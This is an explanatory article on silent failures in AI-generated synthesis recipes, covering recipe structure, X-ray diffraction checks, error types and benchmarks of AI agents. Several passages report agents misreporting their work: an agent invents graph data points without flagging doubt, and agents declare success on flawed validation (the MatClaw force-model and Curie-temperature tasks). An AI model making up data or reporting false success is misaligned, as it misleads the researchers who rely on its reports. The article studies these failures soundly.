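# Silent failures in AI-generated synthesis recipes

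## What is a synthesis recipe, and when is a failure in one silent?

A synthesis recipe is a set of instructions for making a material or molecule, which chemists call the target. It lists the starting materials and their amounts, the equipment, the steps, conditions such as temperature and time, and the tests that show whether the product is the target. The starting materials that react to form the target are called precursors. Chemists have long taken recipes from the methods sections of journal papers. Now they also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write new ones.

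Some AI-generated synthesis recipes are complete and orderly but wrong. A chemist who followed one would get a different compound, a mixture, or nothing. The failure is silent because the software that handles the recipe raises no error and a reader from outside the field notices nothing odd. To recognise a silent failure, it helps to know what a recipe contains and how chemists check whether it worked.

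### The parts of a recipe

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, collected 17,667 recipes from open-access papers and split each into four parts, under a short summary of the target, the method and the intended use. Their worked example is a nickel–vanadium oxide powder for the anode of a lithium-ion battery:

- Raw materials, with amounts: 4.362 g of nickel nitrate, 1.17 g of ammonium metavanadate, and 87.68 g of a salt with a low melting point that serves as the solvent.
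- Equipment: a three-neck flask, a vacuum oven for drying at 70 °C, an electron microscope and a spectrometer.
- Procedure: dissolve the two metal salts, stir at 80 °C for two hours until the solution is clear, and so on to the dry powder.
- Characterization, meaning the tests on the product and their results: coral-like particles of 200 to 500 nanometres, and a yield of about 98% counted on the vanadium.

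Many records contain much less detail than this. Kim and colleagues also examined two older collections that other groups had extracted from journal text. Over 92% of the records in one and 98% in the other lacked something essential, such as the heating temperature or duration. The extraction software lost some of that information, but papers also leave things out. Specialists fill the gaps with tacit knowledge, the practical know-how they seldom write down.

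### Three kinds of synthesis

Solid-state synthesis makes ceramics from powders. The chemist weighs the precursors, grinds them together in a mill and fires the mixture in a furnace, where atoms migrate between touching grains and build a new crystal. One much-studied target is Li7La3Zr2O12, a ceramic that conducts lithium ions and could replace the liquid in a battery. Its precursors can be lithium carbonate, lanthanum oxide and zirconium oxide:

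7 Li2CO3 + 3 La2O3 + 4 ZrO2 → 2 Li7La3Zr2O12 + 7 CO2

The equation specifies the proportions but not the peak temperature, how long to hold it, the number of firings, or whether the furnace contains air or a vacuum. The same elements can form other compounds instead of the target, so what ends up in the crucible depends heavily on those choices.

Atomic layer deposition grows a thin film on a surface from alternating doses of gas. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, describes one cycle as four time intervals: a dose of the precursor, a purge that clears the reactor, a dose of a second gas that reacts with what the first left on the surface, and another purge. For alumina, the two gases can be trimethylaluminium and water vapour. Each reaction stops once the surface has no free sites left (saturation), so every full cycle adds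 the same small thickness. A dose that is too short makes the film grow more slowly, and one that is too long wastes precursor and time. A recipe consists of the two gases, the reactor temperature, the four times and the number of cycles.

A multi-step route builds an organic molecule through a chain of reactions, each starting from the product of the last. According to *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the chemist has to decide which bonds to form and in what order, when to add and remove protecting groups (temporary caps on a reactive part of the molecule), and how to control the three-dimensional shape that each step produces. Chemists usually plan backwards from the target, breaking it into simpler and simpler pieces, a method called retrosynthesis. The team's language-model planner proposed 3,243 routes containing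 33,145 reactions, or about ten per route; the team left laboratory feasibility to later work. Losses compound from step to step. If each of ten steps kept 90% of the material, 35% would remain at the end, and a single failed step would leave none. *Rachel* (2026), which presents a planning system of that name, notes that better prediction of single steps does not necessarily give better routes, because the result also depends on how each decision affects later steps.

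### How chemists measure the product

A furnace run usually leaves powder in the crucible, and it is hard to identify by eye. The standard test is X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of regularly spaced planes of atoms, and X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from planes a distance d apart only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law, nλ = 2d sin θ, where n is a whole number. Every crystalline compound has its own set of spacings and therefore its own pattern of peaks in reflected intensity. A mixture produces the overlaid patterns of its components.

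Chemists turn the peaks into amounts with a procedure called Rietveld refinement. They propose a list of compounds, calculate the pattern that a mixture of them would give, and adjust the calculation until it matches the measured curve. Each compound's contribution to the matched pattern gives its share of the weight. A "phase" here is a distinct crystalline compound, and phase purity is the target's share.

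van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, who attempted 240 syntheses to test how well a model ranks recipes, published one such fit in full, for Li7La3Zr2O12:

| Compound | Share of weight |
|---|---|
| Li7La3Zr2O12 (target) | 91.4% |
| La2Zr2O7 | 5.5% |
| Li2ZrO3 | 3.1% |

This sample is 91.4% phase-pure, with an uncertainty the team estimates at 1 to 2%, depending on the compound. Both by-products contain only elements that are also in the target, so a test for which elements are present would not detect them. Their peaks are also so faint that the published plot magnifies those of La2Zr2O7 three times and those of Li2ZrO3 sixteen times to make them visible. Software proposed the compounds and ran the refinement, and a diffraction specialist then checked every fit by hand, comparing it with alternative explanations of the same peaks.

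Whether a purity of 91.4% counts as success depends on the purpose. It may be enough for a first look at a new compound but too low for a working battery, so anyone counting failures must first choose a threshold. Diffraction also can't always distinguish similar structures. The team could not reliably tell apart the ordered and disordered forms of one of its eight targets. Outside crystalline powders, researchers use other measurements. Film growers track thickness, and organic chemists identify molecules mostly by nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry.

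### Loud and silent failures

A language model learns from a large body of text to estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. When a chemist asks for a recipe, the model picks a token according to those estimates, adds it to the text and repeats this until the recipe is complete. A phrase like "heat at 1100 °C" appears because the training text made it probable at that point. The model doesn't have to calculate what would happen in the furnace, although some systems connect it to software that can. The choice of token is partly random, as Yanguas-Gil points out, so the same request can produce different answers.

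The output can fail loudly or silently. A loud failure is easy to detect because the model refuses, returns text in a format that the next program cannot read, or triggers a software error. Van Tilborg and colleagues excluded unreadable replies when scoring their ranking test, in which the only valid answers were "A" and "B". A silent failure is an output that passes every check applied to it and reads as normal, but would not do what the chemist asked for.

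*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a similar definition, a failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. The paper covers a single personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs, so we can infer little about chemistry from its failure rates, but the concept still applies. It comes from cloud computing, where engineers use the term "differential observability" when an application has a problem but its monitor reports that it is healthy. In Wu's incidents, an error signal existed somewhere in the system but was lost before it reached a person, or a model rewrote it as confident false text. A фaulty recipe can be harder to catch because it may produce no signal at all until somebody measures the product.

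Whether a failure is silent depends on which checks are in place. Suppose a chemist tells a model connected to a film reactor to grow ten cycles of alumina. If the model returns broken JSON (a standard text format for data), the control program's parser, the part that reads the format, reports an error and the reactor does nothing. If the model returns valid JSON with the wrong gas channel, the parser accepts it and the program can run the command. Yanguas-Gil describes a benchmark that counts both as errors by comparing the model's output with the correct command.

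In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) built this difference into their scoring of an AI research agent's cosmology calculations. Their first check passed any output file with at least two columns of numbers, 95% of the expected range and 95% of the expected number of points. By design, it did not test whether the numbers were right. Separate checks compared the agent's settings with the correct ones and its curve with a reference solution. A run could therefore have acceptable settings and produce a file of the right shape that still contained the wrong curve. Silent computation errors were the main way the agent's single-pass runs failed.

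Whether a failure is silent also depends on who reads the recipe. Van Tilborg and colleagues report two firing records for Li7La3Zr2O12 with the same precursors and milling. One calls for 1100 °C in air for eight hours, the other for 550 °C in a vacuum for four. The team varied the conditions on purpose and no model wrote either record, but suppose a model had written the colder one. Every field is filled in, so a parser would accept it, and so would most people who have never fired a ceramic. A ceramist would object to the temperature at once, and would be right to, since this oxide formed only at high temperature in the team's experiments. But the same ceramist might well miss a misplaced protecting group in an organic route. A claim that some share of generated recipes "fail silently" therefore means little unless we know which checks were in place and who read the recipes.

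After parsing, a recipe can go through several other checks. A chemist can compare it with a reference recipe, which is a published recipe for the same target. Experts can grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria with scoring rules. Some of these may be blocking criteria, meaning that a recipe that fails any one of them is rejected whatever its other scores. A second language model, called a model judge, can also do the grading or ranking. The most direct check is a laboratory trial, in which someone carries out the recipe and measures the product.

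### A parallel from scientific software

Software developers have documented a similar error in more detail than is usual in chemistry. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used an AI coding agent to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium moves through reactor materials. Tritium is the hydrogen isotope that fusion plants would use as fuel. The team gave the agent a published paper on how a lithium ceramic releases tritium as it heats up, and asked it to turn the paper's model into working input for TMAP8.

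Defects in the crystal trap the gas until heating heals them and the gas escapes. The equation for the trapped gas therefore needs a loss term for this healing, and the agent left it out. The simulation ran, but it missed the effect of healing and overestimated how much gas stayed trapped. The agent had faithfully followed its source paper, which left out the same term. The developers report that automated checks alone did not reveal the error, and that they found it only through critical human review and extensive testing. In a second task, an agent asked to read data points off a published graph made some of them up without expressing any doubt, and the developers ended up doing the work by hand.

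The missing term closely resembles a recipe step left out because the source papers left it out. The programmers, however, had a measured release curve to check the simulation against. For a material that nobody has made before, no such curve exists until the first laboratory trial.

### Related failures

Invented citations are the best-known fault of language models, but a literature search can expose them, whereas a silent failure such as a wrong firing temperature may take a furnace run to expose. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes invented citations as verifiable in principle, since a real paper either contains the claim or does not. It puts in a separate category bare assertions worded as background knowledge, which give the reader no reference to look up. Firing temperatures in generated recipes often take this form. Even invented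 citations can be missed when nobody checks them. Bhave and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, after authors and reviewers had overlooked them. A recipe can also have false references and still work, or fail even though all its references are genuine.

A refusal is easier to place. It leaves the chemist without a recipe, but nobody mistakes it for one.

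A sound recipe that fails at the bench is the hardest case to distinguish from a faulty recipe. Of the 240 syntheses that van Tilborg and colleagues attempted, seven gave no purity measurement because the sample fused to its crucible, evaporated or got lost. Losing a sample is bad luck, but a fused sample could be the result of poorly chosen firing conditions, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell. Results can also vary when the written instructions stay the same, as they do for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. *Material Preparation Information File (MPIF)* describes two samples of one framework that a single researcher made in one laboratory by an identical procedure. The products differed, although the only change was the supplier of the solvent. *Synthetic and analytical considerations for the preparation of amorphous metal–organic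 frameworks* cites a study across several laboratories in which only one of ten samples of a zirconium framework was phase-pure.

These frameworks are unusually sensitive, and oxides fired in a furnace may be less so. Still, one failed trial is weak evidence against a recipe, and repeats are scarce. *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks* (Sholl, 2026) followed up 130 frameworks 11 to 17 years after their first publication and found no reported repeat synthesis for 83% of them. Even when a generated recipe agrees with its reference recipe, the reference may be known to have worked only once, for one group.

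## What errors hide in a recipe that looks right?

A recipe can list every ingredient, use sensible units and describe a balanced reaction, and still yield the wrong product. The mistake may lie in a number, an unwritten step, the materials, the order of operations, the wording or the choice of target. The table gives an ordinary example of each.

| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
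| Wrong quantity or condition | Firing Li7La3Zr2O12 at 550 °C instead of 1100 °C | The target does not form |
| Missing step | No purge between the two gases in atomic layer deposition | The gases react with each other, and growth no longer stops by itself |
| Unsuitable precursor | A film precursor that breaks down at the reactor's temperature | The film keeps thickening for as long as the dose lasts |
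| Incompatible materials | Two ingredients in one flask that attack each other | The intended reaction fails |
| Wrong order | Forming certain bonds at the end of an organic route instead of earlier | The right atoms in the wrong three-dimensional arrangement |
| Advice too vague to follow | "Fire at a suitable temperature until the reaction is complete" | The chemist has to guess |
| Sound recipe for the wrong target | Instructions for a gallium-doped ceramic when the chemist wanted the plain one | A good sample of another compound |

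One recipe can contain several of these errors, and some mistakes fit more than one row. A missing purge, for instance, is the same as a purge time of zero.

### Numbers and steps

A wrong number is especially hard to spot when it comes from a real paper. *H2O and CO2 Surface Contamination of the Lithium-Stuffed Garnet* (2022) maps which contaminants stick to the surface of Li7La3Zr2O12, which has the garnet crystal structure, at different temperatures and pressures. According to the paper, synthesis in an ultrahigh vacuum at about 800 K (roughly 530 °C) would keep the surface free of water, but those vacuum conditions are impractical, and the usual firing temperature is about 1,000 °C, in dry air. Out of context, the 800 K figure reads like a firing instruction, so a model could easily write "800 K, vacuum" into a recipe and cite the paper. In this hypothetical case, anyone checking the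 citation would find the figure there.

A recipe can also get a quantity wrong while the product looks fine. Yanguas-Gil describes a test in which an agent, a language model connected to tools, tuned five film-growth processes on a simulated reactor. It had to find the shortest dose times that still saturate the surface. The agent almost always reported success, and the growth per cycle was close to its saturated value. But the dose times varied widely over ten runs, even from the same starting point. Only one dose time can be the shortest, so some runs must have used longer doses than needed or stopped slightly short of saturation. The simulation included measurement noise, which would make the exact optimum hard for any method to find. On a real reactor, a needlessly long dose would still grow a good film, and a thickness measurement would not reveal the wasted precursor.

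Published procedures can also have missing steps. *Influence of Ga-Ge Doping on the Structural and Electrical Properties of Li7La3Zr2O12* (2024) and *Impact of Ce Substitution on Structural and Electrochemical Properties* (2025) use almost the same words to describe how to make the garnet with small amounts of other elements, called dopants. The chemist mixes the powders, fires them at 900 °C for eight hours, grinds them again and presses them into pellets. The pellets are then fired in a bed of their own powder for another eight hours at 1050 °C. The 2024 procedure also puts an alumina lid on the crucible during the second firing, to keep out contamination from the air. The 2025 procedure doesn't mention a lid, and neither a chemist nor a model can tell from the text whether the researchers left it off or used one and thought it too obvious to write down.

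### Materials and their order

An unsuitable precursor usually looks right because it contains the right element. To grow a film, the precursor must also turn into vapour, react with the surface and survive the heat of the reactor. If it breaks down in the heat, the reaction no longer stops when the surface is full, and the film grows thicker wherever more gas arrives.

A recipe can also name the wrong second gas. An oxidising gas normally produces an oxide, but with some precursors it produces a pure metal, and chemists grow platinum films with oxygen this way. Yanguas-Gil reports that language models tend to do worse on such counterintuitive chemistry. A model that followed the usual pattern would choose a more sensible-looking gas over the correct one, and a reader who knows only general chemistry might well agree with the choice.

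Two ingredients can each suit their purpose but be incompatible with each other. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an example. In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one, a company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, asked an AI system to find a new reaction that could run from start to finish in one container. The system planned to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond. It set the conditions for 384 experiments, chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots carried it out. The experiments failed to remove the nitrogen. After further checks, the chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all of the experiments were incompatible.

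Neither the AI system nor the chemists noticed the clash beforehand, although the chemists had reviewed the plan closely enough to change it. The mistake also took time to show up. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese account of the same report, the system spent 30 minutes planning the experiments on 12 October. The robots started two days later, and the analysis was ready six days after that. The results included some promising intermediate products, so the batch did not look like a complete failure.

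One experiment without the problem ingredient worked, and the team built on it. They replaced that ingredient and changed other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. Six of seven attempts in a single container then succeeded as well. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the process as conceived and validated in 31 days. The batch with the incompatible ingredients took up at least eight of those days.

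The order of steps matters most in long organic routes, and the clearest example comes from human chemists. Researchers are studying verticillin A, a fungal compound with two identical halves, as a possible cancer drug. In 2009, Mohammad Movassaghi's laboratory at MIT made a relative that differs from it by only two oxygen atoms. The chemists joined the relative's halves near the end and then added four carbon–sulfur bonds. SciTechDaily's *After 50 Years, MIT Chemists Finally Synthesize Elusive Anti-Cancer Compound* reports that the same order failed for verticillin A. Adding the carbon–sulfur bonds last gave the wrong stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space), so the team had to devise a very different sequence.

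A language model asked for a route to verticillin A before that work appeared could reasonably have copied the 2009 order of steps. The precedent was real, the molecules are nearly identical, and the team that knew the chemistry best had tried the same order. Only laboratory work showed that it was wrong.

### Vague advice and wrong targets

A vague recipe is harder to call wrong. "Purge thoroughly" is good advice for film growth, but running the reactor requires a purge time in seconds. In ALDBench, a set of 70 questions about atomic layer deposition, seven experts graded a model's answers from 1 to 5 on quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy. Yanguas-Gil writes that the experts found answers that sounded reasonable but were too vague, along with invented facts and implausible recommendations. Answers to more specific questions also tended to be less accurate.

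That last result suggests that accuracy scores can mislead anyone grading recipes. A vague answer makes few claims that could be false, so it can score well and still be useless in the lab. If a chemist then asks for exact numbers, the model has more chances to be wrong. The detailed ALDBench results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how often newer models give vague answers.

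A recipe can be sound but make the wrong target. The two papers on doped garnets show how this could happen. The 2024 title contains the formula Li7La3Zr2O12, and the 2025 paper is also about doped Li7La3Zr2O12, but neither study made the plain compound. Every sample in the 2024 series contains germanium, and every sample in the 2025 series contains gallium. The 2025 formula also has 6.4 lithium atoms instead of seven. If a chemist asked for plain Li7La3Zr2O12 and a model returned the 2025 procedure, the chemist could follow it exactly and obtain a clean, well-formed product. The recipe would match its source perfectly, so the chemist would have to compare it with the original request to notice the gallium.

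### A balanced equation that fails in the furnace

Suppose instead that the model keeps to the plain compound and gives this recipe for 10 g of Li7La3Zr2O12. Weigh out 3.08 g of lithium carbonate, 5.82 g of lanthanum oxide and 2.93 g of zirconium oxide. Grind them together and fire the mixture at 900 °C for eight hours, then grind it again and fire it at 1050 °C for another eight. The amounts come from this equation:

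3.5 Li2CO3 + 1.5 La2O3 + 2 ZrO2 → Li7La3Zr2O12 + 3.5 CO2

The recipe's equation balances, with seven lithium atoms, three lanthanum, two zirconium, 3.5 carbon and 19 oxygen on each side. The masses are correct for a 10 g batch, and the temperatures match those in the two papers on doped garnets. A program that checked the equation, masses or temperatures would find no errors, but the recipe omits extra lithium and a drying step.

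Lithium evaporates from the powder during firing. Both *Influence of Ga-Ge Doping on the Structural and Electrical Properties of Li7La3Zr2O12* and *Impact of Ce Substitution on Structural and Electrochemical Properties* make up for this with 10% more lithium carbonate than the formula requires. For this batch that means another 0.31 g, or 3.39 g in all. Without the excess, losing a tenth of the lithium would leave 6.3 atoms for every seven the target needs, enough for 90% of the intended product. The leftover lanthanum and zirconium would have to form something with less lithium, possibly La2Zr2O7, which contains none and was the main by-product in the sample that van Tilborg and colleagues published. The 10% figure doesn't suit every firing, because losses depend on the temperature, the time and how tightly the lid fits. The two papers also have nearly identical wording, so they hardly count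 as independent evidence for it.

The drying step concerns the lanthanum oxide. It takes up water from moist air and gradually turns into lanthanum hydroxide:

La2O3 + 3 H2O → 2 La(OH)3

This is general chemical knowledge among people who use the oxide, and they heat it to drive off the water shortly before weighing. Both compounds are white powders, so the jar looks the same either way. The furnace would also drive off the water, but by then the chemist has already weighed out too little lanthanum. If all of the oxide has turned into hydroxide, the shortage works out as follows:

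- 325.8 g of La2O3 contains 277.8 g of lanthanum, which is 85.3% of its weight.
- The same 277.8 g of lanthanum makes 379.9 g of La(OH)3, so it is 73.1% of that weight.
- 73.1 divided by 85.3 is about 0.86, so each gram of powder supplies about 14% less lanthanum than the recipe assumes.

In this batch, 5.82 g of the powder would supply 4.26 g of lanthanum instead of 4.96 g. The chemist would need 6.79 g of the hydroxide to get the right amount. These figures assume complete conversion, which is the worst case, but if only half the oxide had changed, the batch would still be about 8% short of lanthanum.

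The two omissions can also hide each other. With 14% too little lanthanum, the mixture can yield at most 8.6 g of the target, however much lithium it contains. A chemist who remembered that lithium evaporates and added the extra 10% would therefore see little or no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that lithium had never been the problem.

X-ray diffraction might not make the shortage obvious either. If all the leftover zirconium formed Li2ZrO3 and any lithium still unused evaporated, the product would be about 94% target by weight, which is purer than the 91.4% sample that van Tilborg and colleagues published. The 94% figure is only an illustration, because real powders react less neatly, but a chemist who saw such a result would have little reason to suspect the weighed amounts.

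Comparing the generated recipe with published ones would catch the missing lithium excess, which both garnet papers include, but not the missing drying step, which neither paper's synthesis paragraph mentions. The researchers may have dried the oxide routinely or started with a fresh jar. The generated recipe could therefore succeed with a new jar of oxide and fail with one that has stood open for months.

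### Valid commands for the wrong film

The garnet recipe is an invented example, so it can't be used to estimate how often models make such mistakes. Some numbers are available for film growth, because a program can compare each command with the correct one. Yanguas-Gil's review, published in August 2026, tabulates a test in which nine language models each powered the same simple agent for an atomic layer deposition reactor. The agent received a description of the reactor and sometimes a list of earlier experiments, and had to reply in JSON with the channel for each gas and the number of cycles. Some tasks involved doped films, which are grown by alternating two kinds of cycle, and others involved a surface treatment with a single precursor.

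Some requests named the gases, such as ten cycles of trimethylaluminium and water. Others named only the film, such as ten cycles of alumina, so the models had to work out which gases would produce it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.96 when the request named the gases and 0.82 across 30 challenges that named only the film.

| Model | Request names the gases | Request names only the film |
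|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.82 |

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't measure what current models can do. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest, pulls the second average down, and the other eight average 0.87. But newer models did not always do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4 in both columns.

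The scores combine loud failures, such as malformed JSON, with silent ones, such as valid JSON with the wrong channels. The wrong channels can grow a different film or no film. A valid command can also specify the right process but contain a wrong number. The review describes these errors but doesn't count each kind, so readers can't calculate the exact share of silent errors from the table.

In the first column, six models scored a perfect 1.00 when the request named the gases, so they could clearly write valid JSON for this reactor. The same six scored between 0.72 and 0.96 when they had to choose the gases themselves. They probably lost most of those points by writing valid commands for the wrong process. This inference is rough, and it would be weaker if requests that named only the film called for more complicated commands, which are easier to garble.

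The models also tended to do worse on processes that appear rarely in the literature, where a chemist has the fewest published recipes to compare with. The results apply to one agent and one interface, and another laboratory's reactor could give different scores. Yanguas-Gil notes that in a semiconductor factory, cross-contamination or a low yield can go undetected through several further processing steps.

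### Anthropic's blind test of organic routes

A multi-step organic route leaves much more room for error than a choice of gas channels, and there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked specialists to review routes to molecules that their own groups had made or were still making. Kamber (2026), in *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, describes the test, which Anthropic published in November. The four targets came from three professors:

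| Professor | Target | Group's own synthesis | Steps in the models' routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Burns, Stanford | GDGT-4, a membrane lipid with a 68-membered ring and 22 stereocentres | Completed | 29 to 35 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | Triconnarin D, a natural product with six stereocentres | Completed | 27 to 31 |
| Timothy Newhouse, Yale | A two-ring intermediate with five adjacent stereocentres | In progress | 10 to 15 |
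| Sarah Reisman, Caltech | A four-ring compound with ten stereocentres (Reisman withheld the structure) | Nearly completed | 26 to 29 |

A route to GDGT-4 could connect every atom correctly and still produce the wrong three-dimensional form. The molecule has 22 stereocentres, which are atoms, usually carbon, whose attached groups can take either of two arrangements in space. Atoms connected this way can therefore form up to 2²², or about 4.2 million, different three-dimensional structures.

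Three Claude models planned a route to each target, for twelve routes in all. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 and early pre-release versions of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They had one attempt at each target, working from an image of the structure and the same written prompt. They had no access to the internet, the literature or reaction databases, and could only run code locally, for example with the chemistry toolkit RDKit. The runs took 26 to 84 minutes. Kamber reports that nobody edited, selected or corrected the results.

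Using unpublished syntheses is a strength because the models could not have copied the groups' own routes from papers, and the professors could compare each proposal with reactions they had tried at the bench. That experience is a much stronger check than general knowledge of organic chemistry, but if a group never tried a step, its professor can only predict the outcome.

The professors knew the routes only as A, B and C, so a model's name could not sway them. Because models wrote all the routes, the blinding made comparisons between models fairer but did nothing for comparisons with human chemists. Burns still likened the routes to the first plans he expects from graduate students early in their training, and Newhouse compared them with the work of a first-year graduate student. Reisman thought the model could be a helpful tool for the kind of synthesis her group does. These are informed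 opinions from three people, in a report published by the models' developer, not a measured success rate.

In the Burns and Reisman tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that the professors' groups had used or investigated themselves. The professors also doubted some steps, and the models had listed some of those same steps as the most likely to fail. A problem with a warning attached is no longer silent, because the chemist knows to test that step first. Kamber reports such warnings for only some of the doubted steps, so a step without a warning may still fail.

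In the Newhouse and Reisman tests, the models kept to well-established reactions. That probably makes individual steps safer, but it's unclear whether the models can find the less obvious bond to break that would shorten a route. Length matters because losses compound. At a 90% yield per step, a linear 35-step route would leave only 2.5% of the material. Chemists can reduce this loss by building parts of the molecule separately and joining them late.

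All twelve runs produced a complete route, but Kamber reports that one was for the wrong target. A check that only counted finished routes would have passed all twelve.

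## Why does a language model give no warning?

A language model writes a faulty recipe in the same assured style as a sound one, partly because the published recipes it was trained on rarely mention failed attempts or the routine details that specialists take for granted. Lack of feedback is another reason. A program often stops with an error message when given bad input, but a furnace heats whatever the chemist puts in it. If the chemist asks how sure the model is, its answer is only a rough guide to whether the recipe is right. Researchers have documented all of these problems, though mostly in simulations and general quizzes. How much each one contributes to bad recipes at the bench is still largely inferred.

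### Gaps in the published record

Wenhao Sun, a materials scientist at the University of Michigan, helped build two collections of published recipes. Software extracted 31,782 solid-state recipes for one and 35,675 solution recipes, in which the precursors react in a liquid, for the other. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) concluded that models trained on these collections would have limited use in predicting how to make new materials.

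One problem is that the papers are incomplete. When the team checked 100 randomly chosen solid-state paragraphs, 30 did not name a full set of starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have worked out the reaction. Experimentalists told Sun that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 tries, and the paper usually reports only the last one. A model trained on such papers gets few examples of conditions that failed, so it has little basis for learning how far a chemist can stray from the ones that worked. The mined records also have no field for product purity, so a recipe that gave 99% target looks the same as one that gave 80%.

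Some details go unreported because nobody realises they matter, and a model can't learn them from papers that leave them out. Chemists told Sun and David that oxynitrides (ceramics containing both oxygen and nitrogen) can be easier to make in winter than in summer. They also said that a metal container can give a different crystal form of calcium carbonate than a plastic one, and that how someone grinds a powder by hand can affect how a battery material performs. These are anecdotes from private conversations, so we shouldn't put much weight on any one of them.

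Published recipes also reflect chemists' habits. The mined collection contains 237 recipes for the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 and related compounds, and 80% of them use barium carbonate as the source of barium. The carbonate reacts slowly, so chemists often have to grind and fire the mixture several times. Barium peroxide can give the superconductor in 25 minutes, but a little of it turns into carbonate in air, which makes accurate weighing harder. A model that follows the majority would recommend the carbonate. That advice would be inefficient but not a silent failure, because the carbonate does work eventually. The reported firing times are more worrying, because they average 54 hours with a standard deviation of 81 hours, and a badly chosen time would hardly stand out among them.

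A much larger study found a similar habit in organic chemistry. Helen Sneddon of the University of York and Maarten Dobbelaere of Ghent University analysed the solvents in 1.3 million patented reactions. According to the University of York's *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026), more than 60% of the solvents in the most recent patents were hazardous, and this had barely changed since 1976. A Chinese news report on the study, *“绿色”努力后，化学家仍难以摆脱危险溶剂* (王, 2026), reports that the share of reactions using a hazardous solvent rose from about 60% in 1976 to over 70% in 2016. When regulators restricted one toxic solvent, chemists often replaced it with another hazardous one.

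The patent data end in 2016 and don't record solvent quantities. Patents also mostly describe early laboratory work, and companies often remove the worst solvents before large-scale production. The researchers warn that AI planning tools trained on this literature will favour the same solvents, but they did not test this prediction. A recipe with a hazardous solvent would usually still make its target, so it is a silent failure only if the chemist asked for a safer process and didn't get one.

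The best evidence that these gaps make models worse comes from an experiment that Sun and David cite, on crystals grown in hot water under pressure. Models trained on randomly chosen reactions outperformed models trained on a larger set that chemists had selected, and an ingredient's popularity did not correlate with success. However, these were conventional machine-learning models, and a language model is trained on far more than tables of recipes. For example, one paper on the oxide Sr2FeMoO6 explains that firing all the starting materials together produces unwanted SrMoO4, which then persists. The researchers avoided this by combining strontium and iron first and adding molybdenum afterwards. The mining software skipped the results sections where such explanations usually appear, but a language model may well have been trained on them.

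The gaps are therefore well documented, but their effect on language models is an inference. To test it directly, someone would have to train the same language model with and without data from failed experiments and compare the recipes. Better data for this are starting to appear. Technology Networks' *Open-Access Chemistry Dataset Could Speed Drug Discovery* describes a University of Michigan team's open dataset of 50,688 designed reactions that form carbon–nitrogen bonds. The dataset covers one family of organic reactions and would not help with a battery ceramic.

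### Correct code, wrong simulation

The clearest examples of missing tacit knowledge come from computer simulation. In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) built an agent that simulates materials by writing and running its own Python code. They tested it on a single layer of CuInP2S6, a ferroelectric, meaning that it has a built-in electrical polarisation that an electric field can reverse. The polarisation reverses when copper atoms cross from one side of the layer to the other.

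In the first task, the agent had to train a fast model of the forces between atoms, using simulations from an existing model as examples. It chose simulations lasting one picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Copper atoms need about ten picoseconds or more to cross the layer, so none crossed it at any temperature, and the new model learned only how the atoms jiggle in place. The agent then tested the model on another simulation that was just as short. The average force error was 0.082 eV/Å, below the limit of 0.10 in the instructions, so the agent stopped and reported that it had met the goal. It had also fixed two software errors during the task without help.

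For the second attempt, the researchers gave the agent a published paper on the method and required simulations of at least 20 picoseconds. Copper atoms now crossed the layer, which made the test harder. The error started at 0.103 and fell to 0.098 after two more rounds of training. The first model, which was useless, had scored better than this useful one because its test left out the same motion as its training data.

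The second task was to find the Curie temperature, above which the polarisation disappears. The agent reported 230 ± 35 K, but its own results should have raised doubts. Polarisation should shrink as the temperature rises, yet the measure of it was larger at 350 K (0.153 Å) than at 300 K (0.101 Å). The simulations near the transition had not run long enough to settle. Zhang and Yakobson then added one requirement, that the agent use a trial run to check that the results had settled before it started the full series. This time the agent reported 261 ± 10 K and needed eight steps instead of 17.

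Zhang and Yakobson attribute both failures to tacit knowledge that the agent lacked. This explanation fits the first task well, since the researchers had to supply the minimum simulation time. It fits the second less well, because the added sentence told the agent to check but not how, and the agent managed without further help. The underlying language model, GPT-5.4, apparently could already do the check but had not done it unprompted. For a chemist who wants a better recipe, a general request to check for common mistakes might therefore be enough to bring out knowledge that the model already has, but it can't supply a number that the model never learned.

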